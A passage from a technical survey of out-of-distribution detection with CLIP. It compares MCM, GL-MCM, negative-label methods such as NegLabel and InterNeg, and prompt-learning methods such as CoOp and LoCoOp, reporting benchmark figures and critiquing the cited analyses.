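The proof uses the inequality eˣ ≥ 1 + x to show that an OOD image can pass the MCM threshold only if the gaps between its best similarity and the others add up to a large enough total. Under the assumption, the other similarities are nearly equal, so the best one has to be high. When τ is greater than T, it has to be high enough to pass the plain cosine threshold too.

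The assumption doesn't limit how high the best similarity can be. The wolf in the example satisfies it with δ = 0.03, because the similarities for "cat" and "car" are on average only 0.02 below the second-highest similarity, yet "dog" fits the wolf well. The theorem compares two scores and doesn't guarantee that either one rejects a particular unknown image.

Ming and colleagues checked the condition using ImageNet-100, which contains 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes, as the in-distribution data and iNaturalist as the out-of-distribution data. From plots of the scores, they estimated λ₀ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, b ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011, which give T ≈ 0.65. Because they used τ = 1, which is above T, they called the softmax "provably superior" in this case.

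This conclusion depends on how λ is rounded. The denominator Kλ − 1 is 0.1 when λ is 0.011, but only 0.05 when λ is 0.0105, the lowest value that rounds to 0.011. T is then about 1.25, which is above the temperature used, and any λ below about 0.01063 breaks the condition. Estimates to two significant digits are therefore too coarse to show whether the condition holds. Raising the temperature doesn't easily fix this, because it moves λ closer to 1/K, which shrinks the denominator and raises T as well. The formula also treats b as a single number, although it differs from image to image.

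This does not show that the softmax is harmful, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem. On the same pair of datasets, the softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points.

### Class count, model size and prompts

More names give an unfamiliar image more chances to match one of them. Ming and colleagues tested MCM with CLIP-B/16 and found an average FPR95 of 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes, 2.6% with 20, 32.6% with 100 and 42.7% with all 1,000. The range of subjects the names cover also matters. With the 200 bird species of CUB-200 as the known classes, FPR95 was only 7.1%, far below the 32.6% for 100 ImageNet classes. The bird names cover a narrow subject, and few photographs of rooms, landscapes, plants or fabrics come close to any of them.

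The same consideration applies to the near-OOD test. FPR95 was 5.0% with ImageNet-10 as the known classes and ImageNet-20 as the unknown ones, and 12.9% with the roles reversed. Some classes are hard to tell apart, such as the Swiss mountain dog in ImageNet-10 and the timber wolf in ImageNet-20. But ImageNet-20 also contains balloons and starfish, which resemble nothing in ImageNet-10, and the ten ImageNet-10 class names are different enough to leave plenty of room between them for unknown classes.

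Replacing CLIP-B/16 with the larger CLIP-L/14 lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 42.7% to 38.2% and raised zero-shot classification accuracy from 67.0% to 73.3%. Most of the drop in FPR95 came from the two scene collections, while FPR95 on Textures rose from 57.8% to 59.9%. A convolutional version of CLIP had a slightly higher average FPR95, 45.3%, than CLIP-B/16, which is about the same size.

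Averaging the text embeddings of several prompts per class also helped. With five templates, including "A blurry photo of a <label>" and "A photo of many <label>", FPR95 fell from 38.2% to 35.2%. The 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for ImageNet were slightly less effective. The user computes the averages once, so using five prompts per class instead of one doesn't slow the detector.

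### The modality gap

Unlike an average of dog photograph embeddings, the embedding of the word "dog" lies away from the embeddings of other photographs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space, a separation they called the modality gap. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, which is large given that all the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one. Pairs of CLIP image embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, well above the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between an image and a class name, so a photograph of a dog is likely to be closer to an unrelated photograph than to the word "dog".

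Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. The outputs of CLIP's two encoders therefore start out apart, and contrastive training keeps them apart. Its loss only requires an image to be more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, which is possible even when all the images are far from all the captions.

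Other researchers dispute the cause of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation in which the gap remained after training even without the suspected causes, including the separate starting cones, and attributes the gap to the contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, such as insufficient training and biased information in the data. The gap's existence is not in doubt, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as common in models of this type.

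It is less clear how much the gap harms MCM, because the softmax cancels part of it. If all the text embeddings move by the same vector d, then, apart from the effect of rescaling to length one, each similarity of image v changes by the same amount, v · d, and the softmax cancels that change. A score that used the largest cosine similarity without the softmax would change. The harmful part for MCM is any mismatch between the arrangement of the names and the arrangement of the images, e.g., if the names "dog" and "cat" are further apart than pictures of dogs and cats.

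Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, argue that an OOD image can lie close to a text prototype without sharing its meaning, which causes false acceptances. To test this, they averaged two MCM scores, one computed with text prototypes and the other with the average image embedding of each class. This lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 32.6% to 24.2%. However, the image prototypes came from all the ImageNet-100 training images, so the improvement may reflect the additional information about the classes as much as a smaller modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* also cites two earlier studies that tried to narrow the gap after training and reported that performance on other tasks could suffer.

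*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that the prototypes that best classify a set of labelled images are weighted sums of image embeddings, so they lie in the subspace that those embeddings span. A text prototype usually has a component outside this subspace. If the component inside has length p, the text prototype's squared distance from the optimal prototype is at least 2(1 − p), which is 0.4 for p = 0.8.

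Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone can't remove the mismatch, but their bound proves less about detection than this suggests. The component of a class name's text embedding that lies outside the subspace spanned by the image embeddings is orthogonal to every image embedding in that subspace, so it adds nothing to their similarities. It affects them only by shortening the component inside the subspace, possibly by different amounts for different classes. In CLIP-B/16, 512 linearly independent image embeddings span the whole space, which makes the bound zero. The bound stays above zero only if there are fewer than 512 images or their embeddings span fewer than 512 dimensions.

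### Small objects and crowded scenes

MCM compares each class name with a single embedding of the whole picture. If a photograph shows a street with a small dog in one corner, the embedding may mostly represent the street, and MCM may reject the photograph even though it shows a known class. Whether MCM should accept such a picture depends on the user. ImageNet contains many pictures like this. For example, most images in its "stretcher" class also show people.

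GL-MCM (global and local maximum concept matching) adds a score for parts of the image. CLIP's attention pooling forms the image embedding as a weighted sum of features from different regions, and the weights take no account of which objects are on the user's list. The map into the shared space is linear, so the detector can apply it to each region separately, before the regions are added up. With CLIP-B/16 this gives a grid of 14 × 14 regions, each with its own embedding vᵣ. The local score is the best match between any region and any name:

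S_local(x) = maxᵣ,ₖ exp(cos(vᵣ, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵣ, tⱼ)/τ).

The final score is S(x) + w · S_local(x), where S(x) is the ordinary MCM score and the user chooses the weight w. Raising w shifts the score from favouring images that a known object dominates towards favouring images that contain one anywhere. Miyai and colleagues used w = 0.5 for ImageNet and w = 1 for two collections of crowded scenes, MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC. Every ID image from these two collections showed one known class together with at least one unknown class. The table gives the average FPR95 over four OOD sets for ImageNet and five for each of the others.

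| Known classes | MCM | Local score alone | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% | 73.6% | 35.3% |
| MS-COCO, 60 classes | 74.0% | 65.3% | 62.2% |
| Pascal-VOC, 14 classes | 38.9% | 48.7% | 31.1% |

The local score does better than MCM on MS-COCO, where the known object often fills little of the picture, but it is poor on ImageNet. This may be because it takes the maximum over 196 regions, which gives an OOD image 196 chances of an accidental match. With ImageNet as the ID set, it accepted 92% of the OOD images from Textures. The combined score, GL-MCM, was better on average than either part, but with MS-COCO as the ID set it raised FPR95 on Textures from 65.1% to 72.1%. On ImageNet, its average gain was larger in FPR95 than in AUROC, which rose only from 90.8% to 91.5%.

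The local score also needs a high temperature. Lowering its τ from 1 to 0.01 raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 35.3% to 50.7%. The additional comparisons increased the time per image from 19 to 32 milliseconds in a test on MS-COCO. Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for named things, took 87 milliseconds and had a slightly lower AUROC, 87.2% against 87.9%. The local score does not help with the wolf, because a region that shows only its muzzle will match "dog" just as well as the whole picture does.

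### MCM among later detectors

MCM is now mainly a baseline. In the 2026 comparison by Hu and colleagues on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, it ranks eighth of 11 methods that need neither ID images nor training. The table shows results for some of these methods, averaged over the usual four OOD sets.

| Method | What it adds to MCM | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 43.9% | 90.8% |
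| GL-MCM | Local regions | 35.1% | 90.9% |
| NegLabel | Negative labels | 25.4% | 94.2% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | Negative labels and a memory of test images | 18.9% | 96.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Negative labels and prototypes learned from test images | 12.8% | 97.8% |

Moving from GL-MCM to NegLabel changes AUROC far more than moving from MCM to GL-MCM. Local regions improve how GL-MCM represents the image, but the detector still compares it only with the known class names.

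Hu and colleagues also report results on OpenOOD, where MCM has an AUROC of 84.8% on far-OOD images and only 60.1% on near-OOD images, not far above chance. MCM's FPR95 averages 68.5% across the three far-OOD collections, which include iNaturalist and Textures. In the main comparison, it is 32.2% on iNaturalist and 58.5% on Textures, so the third value would have to be an impossible 115% or so to produce that average. The OpenOOD results must therefore come from a different configuration of MCM, perhaps with a different temperature, and may understate what it can do on near-OOD images.

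With the small images of CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MCM had a near-OOD AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 71.0% for CIFAR-100. NegLabel did no better on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, with 70.6%, but it scored much higher on the far-OOD sets, with 89.7% against MCM's 76.0%.

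## Adding words for what lies outside the known classes

MCM can reject the wolf photograph only if "dog" fits it poorly. Adding "wolf" as a negative label gives the photograph a better match than "dog". The main difficulty is choosing negative labels without knowing what the unknown images will show.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided the difficulty by giving CLIP the names of the OOD classes. Their detector applies one softmax to the known and unknown names together and adds up the probabilities of the known ones:

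S(x) = Σₖ p(k | x), where k runs over the known names only.

The table shows the AUROC for CLIP-B/32, without any training images from the datasets.

| Known classes | OOD images | Known names only | With names for the OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.90% | 99.95% |

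For the house numbers, Fort and colleagues added only the word "number". Both values are 94.68% because exchanging the known and unknown sets changes each score to one minus that score and also swaps which images count as known and which as unknown. The researchers themselves tried to pick out CIFAR-10 images from among CIFAR-100 images and reached an AUROC of about 96%, so CLIP came close to human performance when given the right words.

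Ming and colleagues objected that a user may not have such names, and that candidate names may overlap with the known classes. If a name overlaps, the detector counts evidence for a known class as evidence that the image is OOD.

### Names generated from each image

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, also considered it impractical to assume that the names are available. Their detector, ZOC, generates candidates from the test image:

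1. Encode the image with CLIP and pass the result to a text generator, which Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained on captioned photographs from MS-COCO.
2. Generate a description word by word. At each position, keep the k most probable words, so that the candidates are more varied than a single caption.
3. Combine these words with the known class names, apply CLIP's zero-shot classification to the whole list, and add up the probabilities of the known names.

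ZOC needs only a related word to flag an image as OOD, not the exact class name. In one example, the known classes are six vehicles and animals, and the test image shows a boat. The generator doesn't produce "boat", but other words it produces fit the image better than any known class name, so ZOC still flags the image as OOD.

ZOC works poorly with a long list of known classes. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists an average FPR95 of 85.2% for ZOC on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, nearly twice MCM's. The paper suggests that the generator fails to produce useful names for so many classes. Overlap between generated names and known classes probably contributes too. If "dog" is a known class, even a good generator may produce "puppy" or "terrier" for a photograph of a dog, and these names then compete with the correct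 one.

### NegLabel

Jiang and colleagues propose NegLabel, which doesn't try to guess what an image shows. It uses the same thousands of words for every image and prepares them in advance:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, tens of thousands of words, and encode each one in a prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each word with all K class names, and find the value that only 5% of the names exceed. With 1,000 names, this is roughly the 50th-highest similarity.
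3. Keep the M = 10,000 words for which this value is lowest. These are the words furthest from the known names.

Using the highest similarity in step 2 would make the choice depend on a single class name, which might be an outlier. Of the percentiles tested, 5% worked best.

The detector then scores an image with embedding v by

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(cos(v, tᵢ)/τ) / [Σᵢ exp(cos(v, tᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(v, nⱼ)/τ)],

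where tᵢ are the embeddings of the known names, nⱼ are those of the negative labels, and τ is 0.01. This is the same score that Fort and colleagues used, with a general vocabulary in place of the true OOD names.

The table continues the invented example with two negative labels, "wolf" and "guitar".

| Image | Dog | Cat | Car | Wolf | Guitar | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.953 |
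| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.018 |

The wolf image is only slightly more similar to "wolf" than to "dog", but the low temperature magnifies this difference enough to reject the image clearly. With "guitar" as the only negative label, both images score above 0.999, because a guitar resembles neither of them.

Many irrelevant words can still separate the two images. If the list contained 10,000 words with the same similarities as "guitar", the dog would score 0.99 and the wolf 0.69. Each word adds very little to the denominator, but the sum is substantial for the wolf because its best match among the known names is weaker. This only works if "dog" fits the wolf less well than it fits a dog. If a wolf photograph had the same similarities to "dog", "cat", "car" and all the irrelevant words as the dog photograph, it would get the same score, however many irrelevant words the list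 contained.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list with a simplified model that counts how many negative labels match an image. Suppose each label independently matches an ID image with probability 0.01 and an OOD image with probability 0.02. With 100 labels, the expected counts are 1 and 2, and chance variation often reverses the order. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the counts almost never overlap. The gap relative to the standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of labels. However, matches for real words are not independent, and later words on a ranked list may distinguish ID from OOD images less well.

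### Grouping and results

A long list also increases the risk that some negative label fits an ID image by chance. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the 10,000 words into 100 groups of 100, compute a score with each group, and average the results. Suppose an irrelevant word has a similarity of 0.30 with the dog photograph. In a single list, it would lower the photograph's score to 0.12 or less. With grouping, it lowers only one of the 100 scores, and if the others are close to 1, the average is about 0.99.

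Grouping also weakens the effect of a correct match. If "wolf" is the only word that fits the wolf photograph, it lowers one group's score to about 0.02, and the average is again about 0.99. The grouped score is therefore better at detecting OOD images that match words in many groups than those that match one word exactly.

The table shows how much each part contributes on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

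| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% | 90.8% |
| 10,000 random words, no grouping | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| 10,000 random words, grouping | 34.7% | 92.0% |
| 10,000 distant words, no grouping | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| 10,000 distant words, grouping | 25.4% | 94.2% |

About half of the improvement over MCM comes from using a large vocabulary and the ratio score, even when the words are random. Choosing distant words provides most of the rest. FPR95 fell much more on iNaturalist (from 32.2% to 1.9%) than on Places (from 46.2% to 35.6%) or Textures (from 58.5% to 43.6%). Selecting the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and scoring adds about a millisecond per image.

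Because the numerator sums over all the known names, confusion between two similar breeds doesn't lower the score. This makes NegLabel much more robust to covariate shift than MCM. When Jiang and colleagues used black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes as the ID images, MCM had an FPR95 of 70.1% and NegLabel 27.4%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 models misclassify them, the figures were 80.9% and 43.2%.

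### Whether distant words miss the hardest cases

For the dog, cat and car classifier, "wolf" is one of the most useful negative labels, but NegLabel gives it a low priority because it is close to "dog". The selection rule therefore seems to discard the names of near-OOD classes. Jiang and colleagues' tests with different numbers of words somewhat support this concern. The table shows the average FPR95 on the same four OOD sets.

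| Number of words | Most distant words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 2,000 | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

The 100 most distant words perform barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 53.2%. Jiang and colleagues explain that these words, like "guitar" in the example, are far from the OOD images as well as the ID images. Random selection works better for short lists because it includes some words that fit the OOD images. Choosing the most distant words works better at 2,000 words, when the list is long enough to cover more subjects but still leaves out words that resemble the known classes.

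This comparison doesn't settle the question for near-OOD images, because the four test sets consist mostly of plants, scenes and textures. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUROC of 75.2% and an FPR95 of 69.5% for NegLabel on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, compared with 94.9% and 23.7% on the far-OOD sets. Distant words can still help with related classes. With ImageNet-100 as the known classes and ImageNet-10 as the unknown ones, NegLabel lowered FPR95 from MCM's 60.0% to 40.2%.

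The percentile rule also makes the exclusion less strict than it appears. With 1,000 class names, a word can be very close to about 50 of them without penalty. An unknown musical instrument, for example, may stay on the list because it resembles only a few known instruments. "Wolf" would be more likely to be excluded on ImageNet, which has more than 100 dog breeds. Whether NegLabel keeps the name of a near-OOD class depends on how many similar classes the user has listed.

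### Names from a language model

A language model can propose the names that a distance rule tends to discard. Cao, Zhong and colleagues introduced this method, EOE, in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). For each known class, the user asks a language model for other categories that look similar. Li and colleagues give the example "Give three categories that visually resemble a horse". For "dog", a likely answer is "wolf". The detector adds the answers to the known names as potential outlier classes and includes them in its score. The method needs no outlier images, and the user can prepare the names before testing begins.

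In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, EOE averaged an FPR95 of 30.1% and an AUROC of 93.0% on ImageNet-1k, beating MCM but not NegLabel. Its FPR95 was lower than NegLabel's on Places (30.2% against 35.6%), about equal on SUN, and higher on iNaturalist (12.3% against 1.9%). On Textures, it was 57.5%, hardly better than MCM's. A language model prompted for things that resemble a horse is unlikely to output "woven" or "striped", whereas NegLabel's vocabulary includes adjectives. These test sets contain few close relatives of the known classes, so EOE has little opportunity to benefit from the names it was designed to find.

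*NegAS* (2026), a method for object detectors, combines the two approaches. It generates candidate words with a language model and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known class names. Because the minimum depends only on the class name a word resembles least, "wolf" could be kept for being far from "car", even though it is close to "dog".

### Neutral words

The added words don't have to name anything in particular. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds neutral words, which it calls agents, and includes their similarity to the image in the score. An ID image should match its class name much better than it matches the neutral words, while an OOD image may match both about equally well.

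Suppose a neutral phrase has a similarity of 0.20 with the dog photograph and 0.23 with the wolf photograph. If it is the only competitor, the ratio score is 0.9997 for the dog and 0.88 for the wolf. The phrase sets the similarity that the best class name has to exceed. It could help with unknown objects that no vocabulary covers, but it can't identify a wolf, so a wolf that fits "dog" very well still passes.

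The paper reports strong results on large and small sets of known classes and on hard OOD images. Li and colleagues classify the method as training-free, like NegLabel. Other methods learn the negative text by training prompts that express what an image is not.

### Choosing words by their distance to images

NegLabel selects words by comparing them with other words, but its score compares words with images. Xu and colleagues argue that this inconsistency causes errors, because CLIP's training aligns images with texts and doesn't directly control the distances between texts. A word can be far from every class name and still close to photographs of a known class. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph of a triceratops matched the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops".

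Negative labels can cause an ID image to be rejected in two ways. A single negative label may match the image better than any known class name does, as with the triceratops. Or no single negative label does, but together they outweigh the known names. Grouping reduces the effect of a single wrong match but leaves the word that caused it in the list.

Jiang and colleagues had remarked that it would seem better to choose words far from the ID images, but they used class names because a zero-shot method has no ID images. InterNeg, the method proposed by Xu and colleagues, uses 16 images per class and selects the words as follows:

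1. Average the CLIP embeddings of the images in each class i. This gives an image prototype pᵢ.
2. Compute the distance between the class name and this prototype, bᵢ = 1 − cos(tᵢ, pᵢ).
3. Keep a candidate word with embedding n only if 1 − cos(n, pᵢ) > bᵢ for every class, i.e., if no class prototype is as close to the word as it is to its own class name.
4. Rank the remaining words by D(n) = Σᵢ [1 − cos(n, pᵢ) − bᵢ] and keep the top 2,000.

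Suppose the average dog image has a similarity of 0.28 with "dog", 0.29 with "canine" and 0.25 with "wolf". Step 3 removes "canine", which would have competed with the correct name, and keeps "wolf" if it also passes the test for the other classes. The filter can therefore keep near-OOD names. Step 4 still ranks words higher when they are far from the known images overall, but with 1,000 classes, being close to a few of them lowers a word's rank only slightly.

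The new selection improved results slightly, lowering the average FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1% and raising AUROC from 94.2% to 94.6%. It used 2,000 words, and NegLabel's own selection had an FPR95 of 30.4% with that many, so the new criterion works much better for short lists. The full method reaches an FPR95 of 14.0%, but most of that improvement comes from extra negatives it builds from test images while it runs. With those negatives in use, changing the word selection lowered FPR95 only from 14.8% to 14.0%.

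The full method also raised the near-OOD AUROC from NegLabel's 75.2% to 82.2%. The step-by-step comparison covers only the four usual test sets, so it is unknown how much of the near-OOD gain comes from better words.

InterNeg is few-shot by the definition used here, and on ImageNet it uses 16,000 labelled images. Xu and colleagues call it zero-shot because it doesn't train on the ID images. They found that four images per class were enough for the full method to beat the closest competitor, but one was too few.

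### Correcting for known classes in the vocabulary

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, focus on false negatives, which are negative labels that describe a known class. They argue that cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a correct judgement of meaning, so no distance rule can remove all of these words. NegLabel's percentile rule, for example, can keep a synonym of "teapot" because the word is close to very few of the 1,000 ImageNet names and the rule ignores the closest 5%.

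Their remedy is to estimate the effect of such words and subtract it. They treat the vocabulary as a mixture in which a share π of the words describe known classes and the rest are true negatives. For a given image, let U be the average of exp(cos/τ) over the whole vocabulary and V the average over words for known classes. The average over the true negatives is then

N = (U − πV)/(1 − π).

If U is 10, V is 12 and π is 0.5, N is 8. The detector therefore needs no list of which words are true negatives. The score has the same form as NegLabel's, with r · N in place of the sum over r negative labels. In practice, the method has three steps:

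1. Choose 12,000 representative words. A word counts as representative if its 100 nearest neighbours in the vocabulary are close to it.
2. Imitate other words for the known classes by adding a small amount of random noise to the embeddings of the class names. Use these altered embeddings to compute V.
3. Set π to 0.5, divide the words into 100 groups, compute the corrected score in each group, and average.

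On ImageNet-1k, this lowered the average FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.4% to 22.4% and raised AUROC from 94.2% to 94.5%. FPR95 fell most on Textures, from 43.6% to 38.7%, and on SUN, from 20.5% to 16.9%. Peng and colleagues call their results a new state of the art, but their comparison omits CSP, an earlier method that expands the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues list CSP's FPR95 as 17.5% on the same four sets.

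The formula raises doubts about whether the subtraction produces the gain. With embeddings of 512 numbers, the noise is so small that an altered class name has a cosine similarity of about 0.9997 with the original. V is therefore almost the same as the average over the known names, which is the score's numerator divided by K. If we divide the numerator and denominator of the score by that numerator, we get approximately

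S(x) = 1 / [1 + rU/((1 − π)A) − rπ/((1 − π)K)],

where A is the sum of exp(cos/τ) over the known names. The last term, which is the correction, is the same for every image. With 120 words per group and 1,000 classes, it is 0.12. Subtracting a constant can't change the order of the images within a group, although averaging over groups and the random noise may change the final order slightly.

Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the first step, the choice of representative words. That step doesn't measure distance from the known names, so it doesn't exclude "wolf" for being close to one. If so, choosing words that cover the vocabulary well can work better than choosing words far from the known classes, even on test sets where distant words do well.

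### General vocabulary and hints about the test set

Fort and colleagues' result on CIFAR-100, 94.7%, shows what CLIP can do when somebody has already named the unknown classes. NegLabel uses a general vocabulary instead, and its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is only 70.6%, averaged over CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The two experiments used different CLIP models and only some of the same OOD images, but the difference is too large to ignore. A user who knows which unknown classes are likely to appear, such as the wolves around a dog shelter, should supply their names. However, a benchmark result obtained with such names doesn't predict performance on classes that nobody anticipated.

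ZOC, NegLabel and the methods of Xu and of Peng receive no list of OOD classes. ZOC uses the test image, as every detector does. EOE also receives no information about the OOD classes as long as its questions depend only on the names of the known classes. If the user words the questions differently for near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, the detector gets a hint about the OOD classes, though a much weaker one than their names would be.

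A general vocabulary can still suit one test set better than another. The words NegLabel selects from WordNet include botanical terms such as "genus Lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin", which are far from most ImageNet names but close to the plant photographs in the iNaturalist test set. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's FPR95 rose from 1.9% to 65.4% on iNaturalist but hardly changed on Places. Its average over the four test sets was 48.1%, worse than that of MCM, which uses no negative labels. Xu and colleagues obtained 43.0% in a similar test, about the same as MCM.

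The choice of word source matters more than either of the 2026 refinements. With the common words, Peng and colleagues' method lowered the average FPR95 from 48.1% to 42.8%, still far above the 25.4% that plain NegLabel reaches with WordNet. The number of words was also tuned on the same four OOD sets used for the main results, where 10,000 worked best. A user with different unknowns, such as defects in machine parts, may need a specialised vocabulary and a different number of words, and has no OOD images to check either choice.

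## Training prompts to separate known from unknown

NegLabel and its successors select existing words to compete with the class names. Prompt learning instead trains the text itself, usually on one to 16 labelled images of each known class. The trained text can describe the known classes better, represent things outside those classes, or do both.

### CoOp

CLIP's accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that inserting "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than five percentage points. Their method, CoOp (context optimization), replaces trial and error with training. CLIP's text encoder converts each word into a vector of 512 numbers before processing it. CoOp keeps the vector for the class name and trains the vectors around it:

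1. Put M vectors with small random values, usually 16, in front of each class name.
2. Pass the result through the text encoder to get one embedding tₖ per class.
3. Compute the class probabilities p(k | x) for a labelled image x as in zero-shot classification, and take the usual loss −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class.
4. Send the gradient back through the text encoder, but update only the M vectors. Both encoders stay frozen.

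In the standard version, all classes share the same vectors, so CoOp trains 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers. Another version gives each class its own vectors, which helps on some fine-grained tasks. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 points on satellite images. The trained vectors don't have to correspond to any words, and *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) notes that users can't directly observe how training changed a prompt's meaning.

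### Why better classification need not give better detection

CoOp trains only on images of known classes, and its loss falls when an image matches the correct class name better than the other known names. The loss has no penalty for a name that also matches images of an unknown class, such as wolves. If most training photographs of cars show a road, training can lower the loss by adjusting the prompt vectors so that the "car" embedding resembles roads as well as cars. This helps to tell cars from cats and dogs, but it also makes an empty road look like a known class.

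Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, tested CoOp as a detector on ImageNet with CLIP-B/16 and the MCM score. With 16 images per class, CoOp raised accuracy from the hand-written prompt's 67.0% to 72.1% and lowered the average FPR95 from 42.8% to 36.8%. With one image per class, it was slightly worse than the hand-written prompt on both measures. The most accurate classifier they list, CLIP fine-tuned on all the ImageNet training images, reached 79.6% accuracy but was a worse detector than CoOp trained on 16 images per class, with an FPR95 of 42.2% using kNN and 50.2% using ViM.

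### LoCoOp: backgrounds as outliers

LoCoOp (local regularized context optimization) tries to remove the background from the class embeddings. It trains the same vectors as CoOp and takes its outliers from the training images:

1. Divide the image into 14 × 14 regions and map each region into the shared space, as GL-MCM does.
2. Use the current prompts to compute class probabilities pⱼ for each region j.
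3. If the image's true class is not among the region's K most probable classes, treat the region as an outlier. Miyai and colleagues used K = 200 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
4. Add to CoOp's loss a term that pushes the probabilities of these regions towards uniform.

The full loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ · H(pⱼ), with H(pⱼ) = −Σₖ pⱼ(k) log pⱼ(k),

where H is the entropy, j runs over the outlier regions and λ is 0.25. Suppose a photograph of a dog includes a patch of road, and the patch gets probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for dog. Its entropy is 0.38, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. To raise the entropy, training has to weaken the link between "car" and roads. Outlier Exposure has the same aim, but it needs a separate collection of images.

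K has to be fairly large because ImageNet contains many similar classes. A region showing a husky's ear may fit dozens of other breeds better than "husky", and with K = 1, LoCoOp would treat the ear as background. The exact value matters little. Even at K = 980, which leaves about one outlier region per image, LoCoOp was clearly better than CoOp. LoCoOp took about 1.4 times as long to train as CoOp.

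The table shows the average FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Images per class | CoOp, MCM score | LoCoOp, MCM score | CoOp, GL-MCM score | LoCoOp, GL-MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written prompt) | 42.8% | 42.8% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 40.2% | 36.6% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 37.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 30.7% | 28.7% |

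LoCoOp's best AUROC was 93.5%, compared with 90.8% for untrained GL-MCM. With 16 images and the GL-MCM score, its advantage over CoOp came mainly from the two scene collections, SUN and Places. It lowered FPR95 from CoOp's 28.5% to 23.4% on SUN and from 36.5% to 32.9% on Places, but raised it from 14.6% to 16.1% on iNaturalist. The backgrounds of ImageNet photographs are often scenes, so SUN and Places suit the method well. Accuracy fell from 72.1% with CoOp to 71.7% with LoCoOp. Miyai and colleagues attribute the drop to losing useful background cues, such as grass behind a dog.

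Training on background regions gives the prompts little information about animals such as wolves. In a later test with half of ImageNet's hunting dogs as the known classes and other four-legged animals as OOD, LoCoOp had an FPR95 of 61.1%, worse than the 56.4% of MCM, which uses no training.

### Difficult outliers from crops

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for outliers that share features with the known classes. They also train separate prompts to match those outliers:

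1. Cut 256 random crops from each training image and compare each crop with the hand-written prompt for the image's class.
2. Keep the 32 most similar crops as ID examples and the 32 least similar as outliers.
3. Train one prompt per known class, which includes the class name, and 100 OOD prompts, which consist only of learned vectors.
4. Score an image by the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes, as NegLabel does.

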